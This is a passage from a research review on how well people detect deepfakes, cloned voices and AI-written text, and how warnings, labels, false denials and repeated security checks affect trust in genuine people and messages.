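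*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found similar accuracy, 62.5%, when 973 American adults each judged 18 silent clips of everyday scenes. Accuracy was lower when the test resembled ordinary browsing. *As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) presented images, audio and video to 1,276 people in a format modelled on a news feed. Overall accuracy was 51.2%, and participants recognised only 38.8% of the synthetic items.

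Asking questions in a text chat may not help much either. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a chatbot at the same time, then decide which was the person. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a human-like persona. Recognising AI text would also be a poor way to recognise fraud, because honest companies use chatbots to write messages and many scammers still write their own.

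### How a test differs from a call from someone known

Participants in laboratory tests know they are looking for fakes, which gives them an important advantage over people in everyday life. Levine's research on lying suggests that people rarely suspect deceit unless something prompts them to. Barrington and colleagues acknowledge the same advantage in their own listeners, who were giving the voices their full attention. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) adds that most audio tests use short, neutral clips, with none of the urgency, authority or emotion of a scam call. Ordinary phone lines also remove some of the vocal detail that might reveal a clone.

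A live call, on the other hand, gives the listener more to judge by. In a follow-up by Barrington and colleagues, 30 people had a median accuracy of 57% on clips of scripted speech and 77% on clips of unscripted speech. The researchers suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. This advice is sensible but uncertain. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so the researchers could not separate the effect of length from that of unscripted speech. All of the clips were also recordings, which cannot show how a scammer would cope with an unexpected question.

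Knowing the speaker should also help people spot a clone, but it can make the clone more persuasive, because a familiar voice is a reason to trust the caller. There is little evidence on this. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment with a clone of a university professor whose voice the participants knew. They correctly recognised the clone in only 37% of cases. But a professor's voice is usually less familiar than a close relative's, and no study described here has tested people on unexpected calls in a relative's cloned voice.

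Most of these tests also remove context. Cooke and colleagues deliberately left out captions and comments and gave participants no way to check a source. The scores therefore measure only how well people judge by looking and listening. Someone who can't tell a clone of her brother's voice from the real one may still know that he is on a plane, or that he would never ask for gift cards.

### Sensitivity and criterion

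An accuracy score mixes people's ability to tell real from fake with their general tendency to believe or doubt. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, measures the two separately.

The theory assumes that each message gives a person some evidence that it is fake, such as an odd pause or a strange request. Fakes give more of this evidence on average than genuine messages, but the two groups overlap because some fakes are smooth and some genuine callers sound odd. Sensitivity, the theory's name for discernment, is usually measured as *d′*, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion is how much evidence a person needs before calling a message fake, and someone with a strict criterion needs a lot.

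Researchers estimate *d′* and the criterion from two percentages. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of fakes that the person calls fake, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of genuine items that the person calls fake. The formulas are *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and criterion = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], where *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. A *d′* of zero means that the person does no better than guessing. A positive criterion means that the person leans towards answering "genuine", and a negative one means that they lean towards "fake".

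The following estimates of *d′* are approximate because they come from each study's average percentages. Xue and colleagues instead calculated *d′* for each participant and got an average of 0.66.

| Study and material | Fakes called fake | Genuine items called genuine | Approximate *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, cloned voices | 60.8% | 67.4% | 0.73 |
| Shykula and colleagues, older face fakes | 74.5% | 75.5% | 1.35 |
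| Shykula and colleagues, 2025–26 video generators | 52.6% | 76.0% | 0.77 |
| Xue and colleagues, everyday video scenes | 61.5% | 63.5% | 0.64 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, still faces | 31% | 67% | about 0 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, older fake videos | 50% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Cooke and colleagues, mixed media in a feed | 38.8% | 64.6% | 0.09 |

In most of these tests, people recognised genuine items better than fakes because they were fairly reluctant to call something fake. Xue's participants were the main exception, with almost no bias either way (a criterion close to zero). *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* found that online workers leaned strongly towards answering "genuine", so they rarely doubted authentic videos but missed many manipulated ones. Combining ten people's answers made the verdicts more stable but couldn't catch the fakes that most of them had missed. Relatives who discuss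 a suspicious clip in a group chat may therefore confidently agree on the wrong answer.

### How much evidence is enough

The best criterion depends on how common fakes are and what each kind of mistake costs. Treating a message as fake makes sense when the expected cost of wrongly accepting it is greater than the expected cost of wrongly rejecting it. With some rearranging, this gives a rule: treat a message as fake when

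likelihood ratio > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the message were fake than if it were genuine. A strange pause that occurs in 30% of fake calls and 10% of genuine ones has a likelihood ratio of 3. The base rate, *p*, is the fraction of messages that are fake, so there are (1 − *p*) / *p* genuine messages for every fake. The harm from a false alarm is whatever follows from doubting an honest sender, such as a wasted phone call or an offended friend, and the harm from a miss is whatever follows from believing an impostor.

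If 2% of messages are fake, there are 49 genuine ones for every fake. If accepting a fake and rejecting a genuine message are equally harmful, a person should reject a message only when the evidence is more than 49 times as likely to come from a fake as from a genuine message. If accepting a fake is 100 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 0.49, and the person should be suspicious even of a message that looks slightly more genuine than fake.

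In an invented example, someone receives 1,000 messages, of which 20 are fake, and flags 60% of the fakes and 40% of the genuine ones. That person catches 12 fakes, misses 8 and wrongly flags 392 genuine messages. Only about 3% of the 404 flagged messages are fake, compared with 2% of all the messages received.

The likelihood ratio of such a flag is 60% divided by 40%, or 1.5. Under the rule, it is worth acting on only if a miss does at least 33 times as much harm as a false alarm. That may well be true if a savings account is at risk and acting means spending two minutes ringing the bank back. It is much less likely if acting means hanging up on a daughter who really is in trouble. So a weak suspicion can justify a quick check even when it doesn't justify a refusal.

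The *d′* in this example is about 0.5, a little below most of the figures in the table above. Being more or less suspicious changes the number of fakes caught, but hardly changes how much of the suspicion falls on honest people:

| Illustrative person | Fakes caught, out of 20 | Genuine messages doubted, out of 980 | Share of flagged messages that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 12 | 392 | 97% |
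| Same sensitivity, stricter criterion | 6 | 148 | 96% |
| Same sensitivity, looser criterion | 17 | 688 | 98% |
| Sensitivity four times as high, same number caught | 12 | 40 | 77% |

A public campaign that only tells people to be more careful moves them towards the looser criterion. In this example, catching five more fakes means doubting 296 more honest senders. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, but it adds considerable work. Even the person with four times the sensitivity, far above the average in any of these studies, is wrong about three quarters of the messages they flag.

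The rule also treats every false alarm as equally burdensome. If checking wears people down, the 300th check is more burdensome than the first. A tired person would then have a reason to wait for stronger signs of a fake before checking, and would miss more fakes as a result.

### Why people miss rare fakes

In most laboratory tests, half of the items are fake. In daily life, the share is usually much lower, and people tend to miss a larger proportion of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), using a task that resembled baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

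Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested the effect with email in *Hacking the Human*. Participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. An individual attack was significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. The participants had no money of their own at risk, but the task was closer to ordinary office work than a test in which half of the clips are fake.

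Part of the effect is reasonable. Under the decision rule, people should require stronger evidence to call something fake when fakes are rarer, so even a perfectly rational person would miss a larger share of them. The effect becomes a problem when missing a fake would do serious harm and people relax anyway because nothing has happened for months.

Filters make attacks rarer, so the effect may make the remaining attacks more likely to succeed. Filters can still reduce total harm. If a filter cut attacks from 5% of messages to 1%, each remaining attack would have to become five times as likely to succeed before total harm returned to its old level.

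The effect probably matters most for cloned voices of relatives. Many Americans see suspected scams every day, so they get plenty of practice with fake delivery texts. Far fewer have ever encountered someone posing as a friend or relative, so for most people such a call would be their first.

### Confidence is a poor guide to when to check

People could check much less if they knew when their own judgment was reliable. In Verasight's November 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults, *AI-generated video detection inspires confidence in seven-in-ten Americans*, 71% said they were at least somewhat confident that they could recognise AI-generated videos. That does not prove overconfidence, since someone who is right 62% of the time could fairly be called "somewhat confident".

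Xue and colleagues measured it more carefully by asking participants to predict their scores. On average, participants expected to get 61.9% right and got 62.5%, but only because large errors in both directions cancelled out. The lowest-scoring quarter expected 59% and got 45%, while the highest-scoring quarter expected 64% and got 82%. Participants also ranked themselves an average of about 13 percentile points too high compared with other people.

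Some of that pattern is luck, because with only 18 videos each, chance alone would spread people's scores by a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the actual figure was about 14. Many people in the bottom quarter would probably have done better on a longer test. Even so, confidence differed so little between the best and worst scorers that it would be a poor guide to which videos to check. Participants who were more certain than accurate were also more inclined to call videos human-made and more willing to share them, although the study can't show that overconfidence was the cause.

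Familiarity with deepfakes did not help either. Cooke and colleagues found that people who had not previously known about synthetic media were 51.1% accurate, while those who said they knew a lot were 51.9% accurate. Age matters because grandparents are a traditional target of fake distress calls, but the evidence on its effect is less consistent. Older participants did worse in Cooke's study, particularly with audio, and in Xue's, but Barrington and colleagues found that the listener's age had no effect on recognising cloned voices.

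### Whether training helps

Training helps somewhat in laboratory tests. In the meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, average accuracy was 65.1% with attempts to improve detection. These attempts included assistance from AI and videos altered to exaggerate signs of fakery, so the figure does not measure how well people can learn to detect fakes unaided. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, found an accuracy of 62.2% in similar experiments with faces and advised caution about the Figure's practical relevance.

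For voices, participants in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* improved over successive rounds. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) concludes that short training on particular cues can reduce listeners' uncertainty but does not close the gap. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to artificial voices, but the listeners got no better at identifying them. Erscoi and Kinnunen's untrained listeners also rated the quality of synthetic and real speech differently, even when they failed to mark the synthetic parts. People may be picking up differences that they have not learned to use, so better training may help.

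Choosing which clues to teach is difficult. Barrington's listeners often mentioned background noise as a clue, but it had no significant effect on their accuracy. The least accurate listeners relied on breathing as much as on inflection. The drop in scores that Shykula and colleagues found suggests that even clues that work can disappear with the next generation of software. Holmes, Somoray and colleagues (2025) write in *Spotting fakes* that improving human detection "has proven difficult".

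Training can also appear to work when it has only made people more suspicious. If people catch a larger share of fakes after a course, researchers need to check whether those people also reject more genuine items. Even a real improvement may not save much work. Suppose training raised the accuracy of the person in the illustrative example from 60% to 65% for both fake and genuine messages. They would catch one more fake and doubt 49 fewer honest senders, but 343 of the 356 messages they flagged would still be genuine.

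## How doubt about fakes spreads to genuine people and messages

People who learn about deepfakes may get better at telling real from fake, or they may simply doubt more of what they see and hear. Researchers can tell which has happened only by testing how people judge genuine material, which early experiments often left out. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, found that only one of the earlier experiments on deepfake warnings had included a real video for comparison.

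### What happens when people see a deepfake

In 2020 the political communication researchers Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick published an experiment in which 2,005 British adults each watched one of three versions of a deepfake. In it, Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Two versions were short clips with no explanation. The third was the full video, which reveals that the comedian Jordan Peele is supplying the voice. When asked whether Obama had ever used that insult about Trump, 15% to 17% of each group said yes, so the short clips fooled no more people than the full video did. But the short clips left more people unsure, with 35.1% and 36.9% answering "I don't know", compared with 27.5% after the full video.

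People who were unsure also reported less trust in news on social media, and Vaccari and Chadwick concluded that deepfakes can lower trust by creating uncertainty. Seeing a short clip made people 8.5 percentage points more likely to be unsure, and being unsure was associated with a drop of 0.175 points in trust, on a question with four possible answers. Multiplied together, these give a tiny effect, a fall of about 0.015 points. Participants were randomly assigned to clips but not to feeling unsure, so something else about the unsure people may explain their lower trust. Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* that every participant saw a deepfake of some kind. The full video may therefore have reassured people, rather than the short clips unsettling them.

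A fake can also lower trust by persuading people that something bad has happened. *False failures, real distrust* (Ahmed, Masood and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a social media post showing an AI-generated image of a collapsed bridge. The bridge was in Detroit for American participants and in the west of Singapore for Singaporeans, and control groups saw no post. Everyone then rated the statement "I do not trust the government to do the right thing" from 1 to 5. Among 303 Americans, distrust averaged 3.48 with the image and 3.19 without it, a small difference (*d* = 0.24, or about a quarter of a standard deviation). Among 310 Singaporeans, the averages were 2.46 and 2.51, which is no real difference.

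Ahmed and colleagues suggest that polarised politics and media make Americans quicker to blame their government, while Singaporeans hear a more consistent account of theirs as competent. This is plausible, but the two countries differ in too many ways for one experiment to test it. The contrast is also uncertain. Going by the published averages, the image had an effect about 0.34 points larger in the United States (standard error about 0.2), and chance alone would produce a gap that big about one time in twelve.

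It is also unclear how much the result has to do with deepfakes. A genuine photograph of a collapsed bridge might have raised distrust of the government just as much, and with good reason. The experiment is therefore better evidence that false bad news can damage a government's reputation than that fakes make people doubt genuine things.

### General warnings and false labels

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested a kind of warning people often see in the news. Some participants read above a video that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes, which can make people appear to say things they never said. The researchers did not tell them that the video was fake.

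In the first study, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. On a seven-point scale, the warning raised belief that the video was a deepfake by 0.5 points among people who saw the deepfake (*d* = 0.3) and by 0.73 points among those who saw the real recording (*d* = 0.5). The difference between the increases could be due to chance, but the warning clearly did not help people tell the videos apart, so it changed their criterion without improving their sensitivity.

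The second study used genuine footage from 2002 of Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising to protect abortion rights. Among 1,925 people who knew his party, the warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6% (*d* = 0.2 on the full scale). It also led fewer people to say, correctly, that Romney had ever supported access to abortion (a drop of 14.1 percentage points). His position was unusual for a Republican, which probably made the clip easier to doubt. People could doubt a surprising message from a real friend or bank for the same reason.

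Clark and Lewandowsky compared this kind of general warning with a notice that the particular video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". In their first two experiments, Americans watched a supposed local official admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In the third, British participants watched a supposed vegan influencer confess to eating meat. The researchers made a real version of each video, with an actor, and a deepfake version. For the bribe video, they also made a control version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words.

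The notice reduced the deepfakes' influence but left much of it in place. In the first experiment, 75 people who knew that the video had been flagged rated the official's guilt at 0.87 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −0.40 among 100 people who saw the control version (*d* = 0.96). Of the 52 who agreed that the video was fake, 28 still used what he said in it to conclude that he was guilty. The second experiment, with 275 participants, gave a similar but smaller result (*d* = 0.60). In the third, which had 223 participants, 56% of those who saw the flagged deepfake judged the influencer guilty because of the video, compared with 87.5% of those who saw it without a notice. However, the stories were invented, and participants had little other information. Some may have treated the confession as part of the plot, which the researchers say they cannot rule out.

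Other participants saw a real video with the same notice, which was false in their case. In the second experiment, many believed it. They rated the bribe video at 0.97 for being a deepfake, compared with −0.18 among people who had read only a general warning. About 66% judged the official guilty because of the video, compared with 90% of those who had read no warning. In the third experiment, the false notice had almost no effect. With the notice, 79% judged the influencer guilty because of the video, compared with 83% without it. It is hard to say why the results differed, because the two experiments used different videos in different countries and years, and each group had only about 40 to 60 people.

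The table shows how far each warning changed people's belief that a genuine video was a deepfake. All the ratings used seven-point scales.

| Experiment and genuine video | What people read | Compared with | Change in belief that it was fake | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ternovski and colleagues, fictional politician | General warning | No warning | +0.73 | 0.5 |
| Ternovski and colleagues, Mitt Romney | General warning | No warning | +0.26 | 0.2 |
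| Clark and Lewandowsky, bribe | General warning | No warning | −0.51 (not significant) | −0.38 |
| Clark and Lewandowsky, bribe | False notice | General warning | +1.15 | 0.83 |
| Clark and Lewandowsky, vegan influencer | False notice | No warning | +0.21 (not significant) | 0.12 |

The studies disagree about general warnings. Clark and Lewandowsky's comparison in the third row had only 39 people in each group, but its confidence interval (−0.82 to 0.07) still suggests that an increase like those Ternovski and colleagues found is unlikely. Their general warning did, however, lower ratings of the official's guilt, from 2.18 to 1.49 for the real video and from 2.14 to 0.73 for the deepfake.

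Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against general warnings because they may add to cynicism about all video. Their own figures don't entirely support this advice. The warning reduced reliance on the fake video about twice as much as it reduced reliance on the real one. If this held up in a larger study, it would mean the warning helped people tell fake video from real, but the groups were so small that the difference could easily be chance.

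### Teaching people what to look for

More specific advice seems to do less damage to trust in genuine material. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) found that brief tips about visible flaws helped people detect deepfake images without making them more sceptical of authentic ones. Similar tips had increased scepticism in other studies. The paper suggests this was partly because one of those studies paired images with news headlines, so people's existing beliefs about the news affected their judgments, and another used only faces.

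A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reports that both written information and interactive games helped people spot political deepfakes. But Twomey and colleagues cite an intervention that improved people's ability to identify deepfakes while reducing their ability to identify real media by 9%.

### Labels on AI-generated content

A label on one post should cause less general doubt than a warning about deepfakes, because it gives people a reason to doubt only that post. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested this with a probability sample of British adults, half of whom saw a text labelled as AI-generated. The label made the text seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-generated arguments about public policies. The arguments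 were about equally persuasive whether the researchers attributed them to an AI model, a human expert or nobody.

*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a similar gap between belief and behaviour in earlier work on labels. Labels reduced belief in misleading posts, but a label that only identified a post as AI-made had little effect on whether people intended to engage with it. Labels that warned of possible harm did more to discourage sharing.

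Putting warning labels on only some items can make people find the others more credible. Researchers call this the implied truth effect, and according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), it persists after participants have heard how the labelling works. The effect helps honest people whose posts have no label, but it also helps fraudsters, who have no reason to label their fakes.

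### The liar's dividend

Someone caught on a genuine recording can claim that it is a deepfake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of such a lie the "liar's dividend". The dividend depends on people knowing that convincing fakes exist, so it should grow with that awareness, even if few fakes are circulating. Politicians used similar defences before deepfakes were common. In 2017, Spain's foreign minister responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen "fake photos".

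In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling true stories misinformation, using five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story misinformation. One version of the reply said that it is hard to know what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents. In most of the experiments, the comparison group read no reply.

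False replies raised support for the politician among people who had read about the scandal. In February 2021, appealing to uncertainty raised it by 0.19 standard deviations, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.15. In a repeat of the experiment in November 2022, the figures were 0.24 and 0.21. In the 2021 experiment, about 44% of those who read no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false reply.

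Denying the scandal mostly failed to raise support for the politician when people had watched it on video. In 2021, neither blaming opponents nor appealing to uncertainty worked. In 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, but appealing to uncertainty failed again. Schiff and colleagues had expected video to be harder to dismiss. They also note that the text and video denials were not quite equivalent, because the politician only had to deny the text story but had to claim that somebody had made a deepfake in the video case. The small effect in 2022 may have come from greater awareness of deepfakes or from stronger partisan feeling just after an election.

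This fits poorly with the theory, because the version that failed against video both times was the appeal to uncertainty, which relies most directly on the idea that anything could be fake.

A newer experiment did find a liar's dividend for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. Participants were asked to imagine seeing it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk, and then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership ability more than a point higher on a seven-point scale. Their belief that the video had been manipulated was also about a point stronger.

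These findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because Schiff and colleagues compared falsely calling a video fake with staying silent, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with apologising. Apologising confirms the accusation, so almost any denial should do better. The mediation analysis in the German study is consistent with this. People's belief that the video was manipulated explained only 0.20 of the 1.22-point advantage, or about a sixth. Much of the rest may reflect the harm done by admitting to being drunk at work.

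People also dismiss genuine recordings without encouragement from the person shown. Twomey and colleagues analysed 4,869 tweets about deepfakes and the war in Ukraine from the first seven months of 2022, and found that much of the misinformation came from people calling real footage fake. Some users believed that world leaders had died and been replaced by deepfakes. The researchers collected only tweets that mentioned deepfakes, so they could not measure how common such suspicion was among people following the war.

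Such mistakes can hurt innocent people. Ternovski and colleagues describe a case in which police accused a Pennsylvania woman of making a deepfake of high-school cheerleaders vaping. The arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye", but video forensics experts found no evidence of manipulation.

### Suspicion of AI in profiles and conversations

Videos of politicians are very different from the messages and calls that people have to judge every day. The experiments closest to these concern profiles and messages that people suspect AI wrote. This suspicion is milder than suspecting that the sender is an impostor, since an honest person may use AI to write, but the experiments still show how doubt about a message affects opinions of its sender.

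In 2019 Jakesch and colleagues showed participants Airbnb host profiles, all written by people, and led some participants to believe that AI had written them. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, this belief reduced trust only when participants thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Jakesch and colleagues named this the Replicant Effect. It suggests that people distrust individuals who seem to be using AI when others are not, rather than objecting to AI writing as such.

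Most online settings now mix genuine and fake content that people cannot easily tell apart. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon reviews, argues that Amazon is one of these settings, because readers cannot verify who wrote a book and may suspect any book.

Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) studied live text conversations in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*. In some conversations, participants could use "smart replies", the short answers that messaging apps suggest. Using the suggestions made people's language more positive, and their partners saw them as closer and more cooperative. Yet people who suspected their partner of using smart replies judged that partner more harshly. The researchers controlled who had access to the suggestions but not who became suspicious, so some people may have disliked their partner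 first and then attributed the partner's coldness to smart replies.

The mere possibility of AI use does not seem to cause the same harm. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), participants who did not know whether a sender had used AI formed almost the same impression as those who knew the sender had not. Participants were much more critical only when they were certain that the sender had used AI. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found that readers could barely tell which posts AI had altered, assumed when in doubt that a person had written them, and rated both kinds as equally trustworthy. Levine's truth-default theory would predict these results, since a general awareness of AI gives no reason to doubt a particular sender.

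Knowing for certain that AI was used lowers trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites 13 preregistered experiments, with a total of more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust whether or not people had already suspected it. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) may explain why. Its participants thought that a message labelled as AI-assisted revealed less about the sender's character. An apology, for example, is weaker evidence that the sender cares if software chose the words.

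Familiarity may reduce the loss of trust. Haider, Prabha and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education*, built an AI copy of a surgeon's face and voice to answer questions about recovering from surgery. All 30 patients who tried it found it trustworthy, although they knew it was artificial. This is weak evidence, because they already knew the surgeon, were sitting in the clinic and had no other version to compare it with. But it does show that people can accept a cloned face and voice when they know who is behind it.

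### Whether doubt attaches to the person, the channel or everyone

In these experiments, people mainly doubted a particular person or message that they had some reason to suspect, such as a label, a denial from the person shown or a hunch that a chat partner was using AI. The main exception is the general warning used by Ternovski and colleagues, which made people doubt a video without singling it out, although the warning appeared directly above the video.

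There is less evidence that doubt spreads to a whole channel. Vaccari and Chadwick found only a very small drop in trust in news on social media. Schiff and colleagues expected false claims of misinformation to reduce trust in the media but generally found no such effect. Grohmann and colleagues also found no such effect. In the German study, people who thought the genuine video was manipulated trusted the media less (a correlation of −0.20), but they may already have distrusted the media.

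None of these studies measured whether deepfakes lower trust in other people generally, and none involved phone calls. Calls could well be different, because news organisations have names and reputations that help people decide which reports to believe. A call from an unknown number looks the same whether it comes from a real fraud team or an impostor, so the person answering may come to doubt phone calls in general.

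### Whether recordings can still serve as evidence

Philosophers disagree about how much deepfakes should reduce trust in recordings. Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes reduce the amount of information videos carry. A video is good evidence of an event if the video would be unlikely to exist had the event not happened. As convincing fakes become easier to make, a video is more likely to exist even if the event it shows never happened.

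When fakes become easier to make, even a genuine video becomes weaker evidence, because the likelihood ratio described in the previous section falls. Suppose that a politician who takes a bribe has a 50% chance of appearing in a video of it, while an innocent politician has a 1% chance of appearing in a fake one. The video is 50 times as likely if the politician is guilty, so someone who was 10% sure of the politician's guilt should be about 85% sure after seeing it. If cheap software raises the innocent politician's chance to 5%, the ratio falls to 10, and the same video should leave that person only about 53% sure, even if it is genuine.

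In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), Regina Rini argues that recordings support people's trust in what others tell them. A recording can settle a dispute about what somebody said, and the possibility of being recorded encourages people to speak truthfully and carefully. If anyone can plausibly dismiss a recording as fake, both benefits weaken, and people lose some of their reason to trust ordinary testimony as well.

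Joshua Habgood-Coote argues in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023) that recordings were reliable because journalists, archivists and others followed norms for making and sharing them, and risked their reputations if they broke those norms, not simply because a machine made the recordings. People have staged and retouched photographs for as long as photography has existed. On this view, deepfakes are a new form of an old problem, and better detection technology will not be enough if those practices break down.

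The two sides agree that a video of unknown origin is weak evidence, but they differ over how much of people's trust ever rested on the image alone. Habgood-Coote's argument is persuasive for news, where viewers can ask who published a video and what that publisher has to lose. Fallis's argument better fits the case of a parent who hears a child's voice on the phone, because no editor has checked the call and most families relied only on recognising the voice.

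His argument also implies that some loss of trust is correct. If a familiar voice has become weaker evidence of who is calling, people are right to rely on it less. This does harm when they have no better evidence to use instead, because honest callers then lose credibility too.

### How strong and lasting the effects are

The evidence on this is thinner than public concern about deepfakes might suggest. In *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) searched for studies of how viewing deepfakes affects beliefs, memories and behaviour. They started with 2,004 papers published up to April 2024 and found only 22 that qualified.

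Eight of those studies found effects on beliefs, but the subjects ranged from politicians' reputations to young women's body image. Only two concerned trust in authentic information. One was Vaccari and Chadwick's, and the other found that seeing a deepfake of a public figure changed how people judged real information about that person. The few studies related to behaviour mostly dealt with sharing deepfakes, and none observed what people did afterwards in real life.

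It is also unclear whether deepfakes do more harm than simpler falsehoods. Six of the 22 studies compared them with misinformation in other formats. Two found that deepfakes were no better than text at creating false memories, two found them no more credible than text, and two found them more credible. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports a result similar to the first four, from two experiments with 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020.

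All 22 studies measured their outcomes immediately after people had seen the deepfake, so they cannot show whether any effect lasts. Ching and colleagues raise the possibility of a "sleeper effect", in which people remember a message but forget why they should discount it. A deepfake that viewers reject today could influence them more next month. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes later experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which researchers questioned the same people three times. Deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised that the videos were fake. This finding concerns harm to the people depicted rather than doubt about genuine recordings.

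Ternovski and colleagues leave open whether the doubt caused by their warning fades, and how quickly. They also point out that people outside a laboratory may be exposed to such warnings much more, because the news repeats them. One sentence above one video is a poor approximation of years of such reports, and a worse one of daily suspicious texts and calls.

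## How repeated checking wears people down

Checking a suspicious message takes more effort than doubting it, and the fourth claim in the chain is that people tire of making that effort repeatedly. Most of the evidence comes from research on passwords, software warnings and phishing emails, and much of it predates convincing deepfakes.

### The NIST interviews

For the study of security fatigue that NIST announced in 2016, researchers interviewed 40 people in the Washington, D.C., area and central Pennsylvania from January to March 2011, according to eWeek's *How 'Security Fatigue' Affects Our Choices Online* (2016). They asked about online shopping and banking, and about security terms, icons and tools. Participants expressed fatigue so often without being asked about it that the researchers went back through the transcripts looking for it. Internet Society's *'Security Fatigue' Complicates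 the Battle Against Data Breaches* (2016) reports that they found it in 25 of the 40 interviews.

People complained about having to remember passwords and PINs and about getting locked out of their own accounts. One participant had stopped paying attention to virus alerts and said, "I think I am desensitized to it." Others sounded resigned. They wondered how they could protect their data when large organisations kept getting hacked, or thought security was their bank's job. The researchers saw signs of security fatigue in resignation, a sense of lost control, fatalism, playing down risks and avoiding decisions. NIST warned that people in this state may act on impulse, pick the easiest option or ignore security rules.

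CyberScoop's *NIST study warns on cyber ‘security fatigue’* opened by saying that a majority of computer users suffer from the condition, although it later explained that the interviewees did not represent the US population. A count of 25 out of 40 interviewees cannot show how common security fatigue is. Even if the researchers had picked the 40 people at random nationwide, the true share could have been anywhere from about 47% to 76%. The interviewers also did not ask about fatigue, so some of the other 15 may have felt it without mentioning it, and some of the 25 may have complained about passwords but still followed every rule.

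Interviews like these also can't show that tiredness caused anyone's behaviour. One participant said that anybody who wanted to steal an email about making blueberry muffins was welcome to it. The researchers counted such remarks as a symptom of fatigue, but this person may have reasonably judged that the email was not worth protecting.

### Getting used to warnings

People respond less and less to something that keeps recurring, which psychologists call habituation. For example, people stop hearing a ticking clock. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that.

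In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) studied habituation over five consecutive days. They scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eyes while they looked at pictures of software, including 40 warnings that each appeared four times a day. The participants' gaze settled on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Their attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. The researchers also added new pictures every day to separate habituation from ordinary tiredness. People can therefore stop noticing warnings without being tired of them.

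The same team then ran a field experiment to see whether habituation changes what people do. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked three apps each weekday on their own phones. Before each download, a notice listed the app's permissions. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data, and quizzed them on these rules. Students saw about five notices a day. They rejected 87% of the dangerous apps at the start and 64% by the end.

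The appearance of the notices made a large difference. The rejection rate fell from 87% to 55% among students whose notices always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose notices kept changing. A break of a day or more also roughly doubled the odds that a student would reject the next dangerous app, although that estimate is imprecise.

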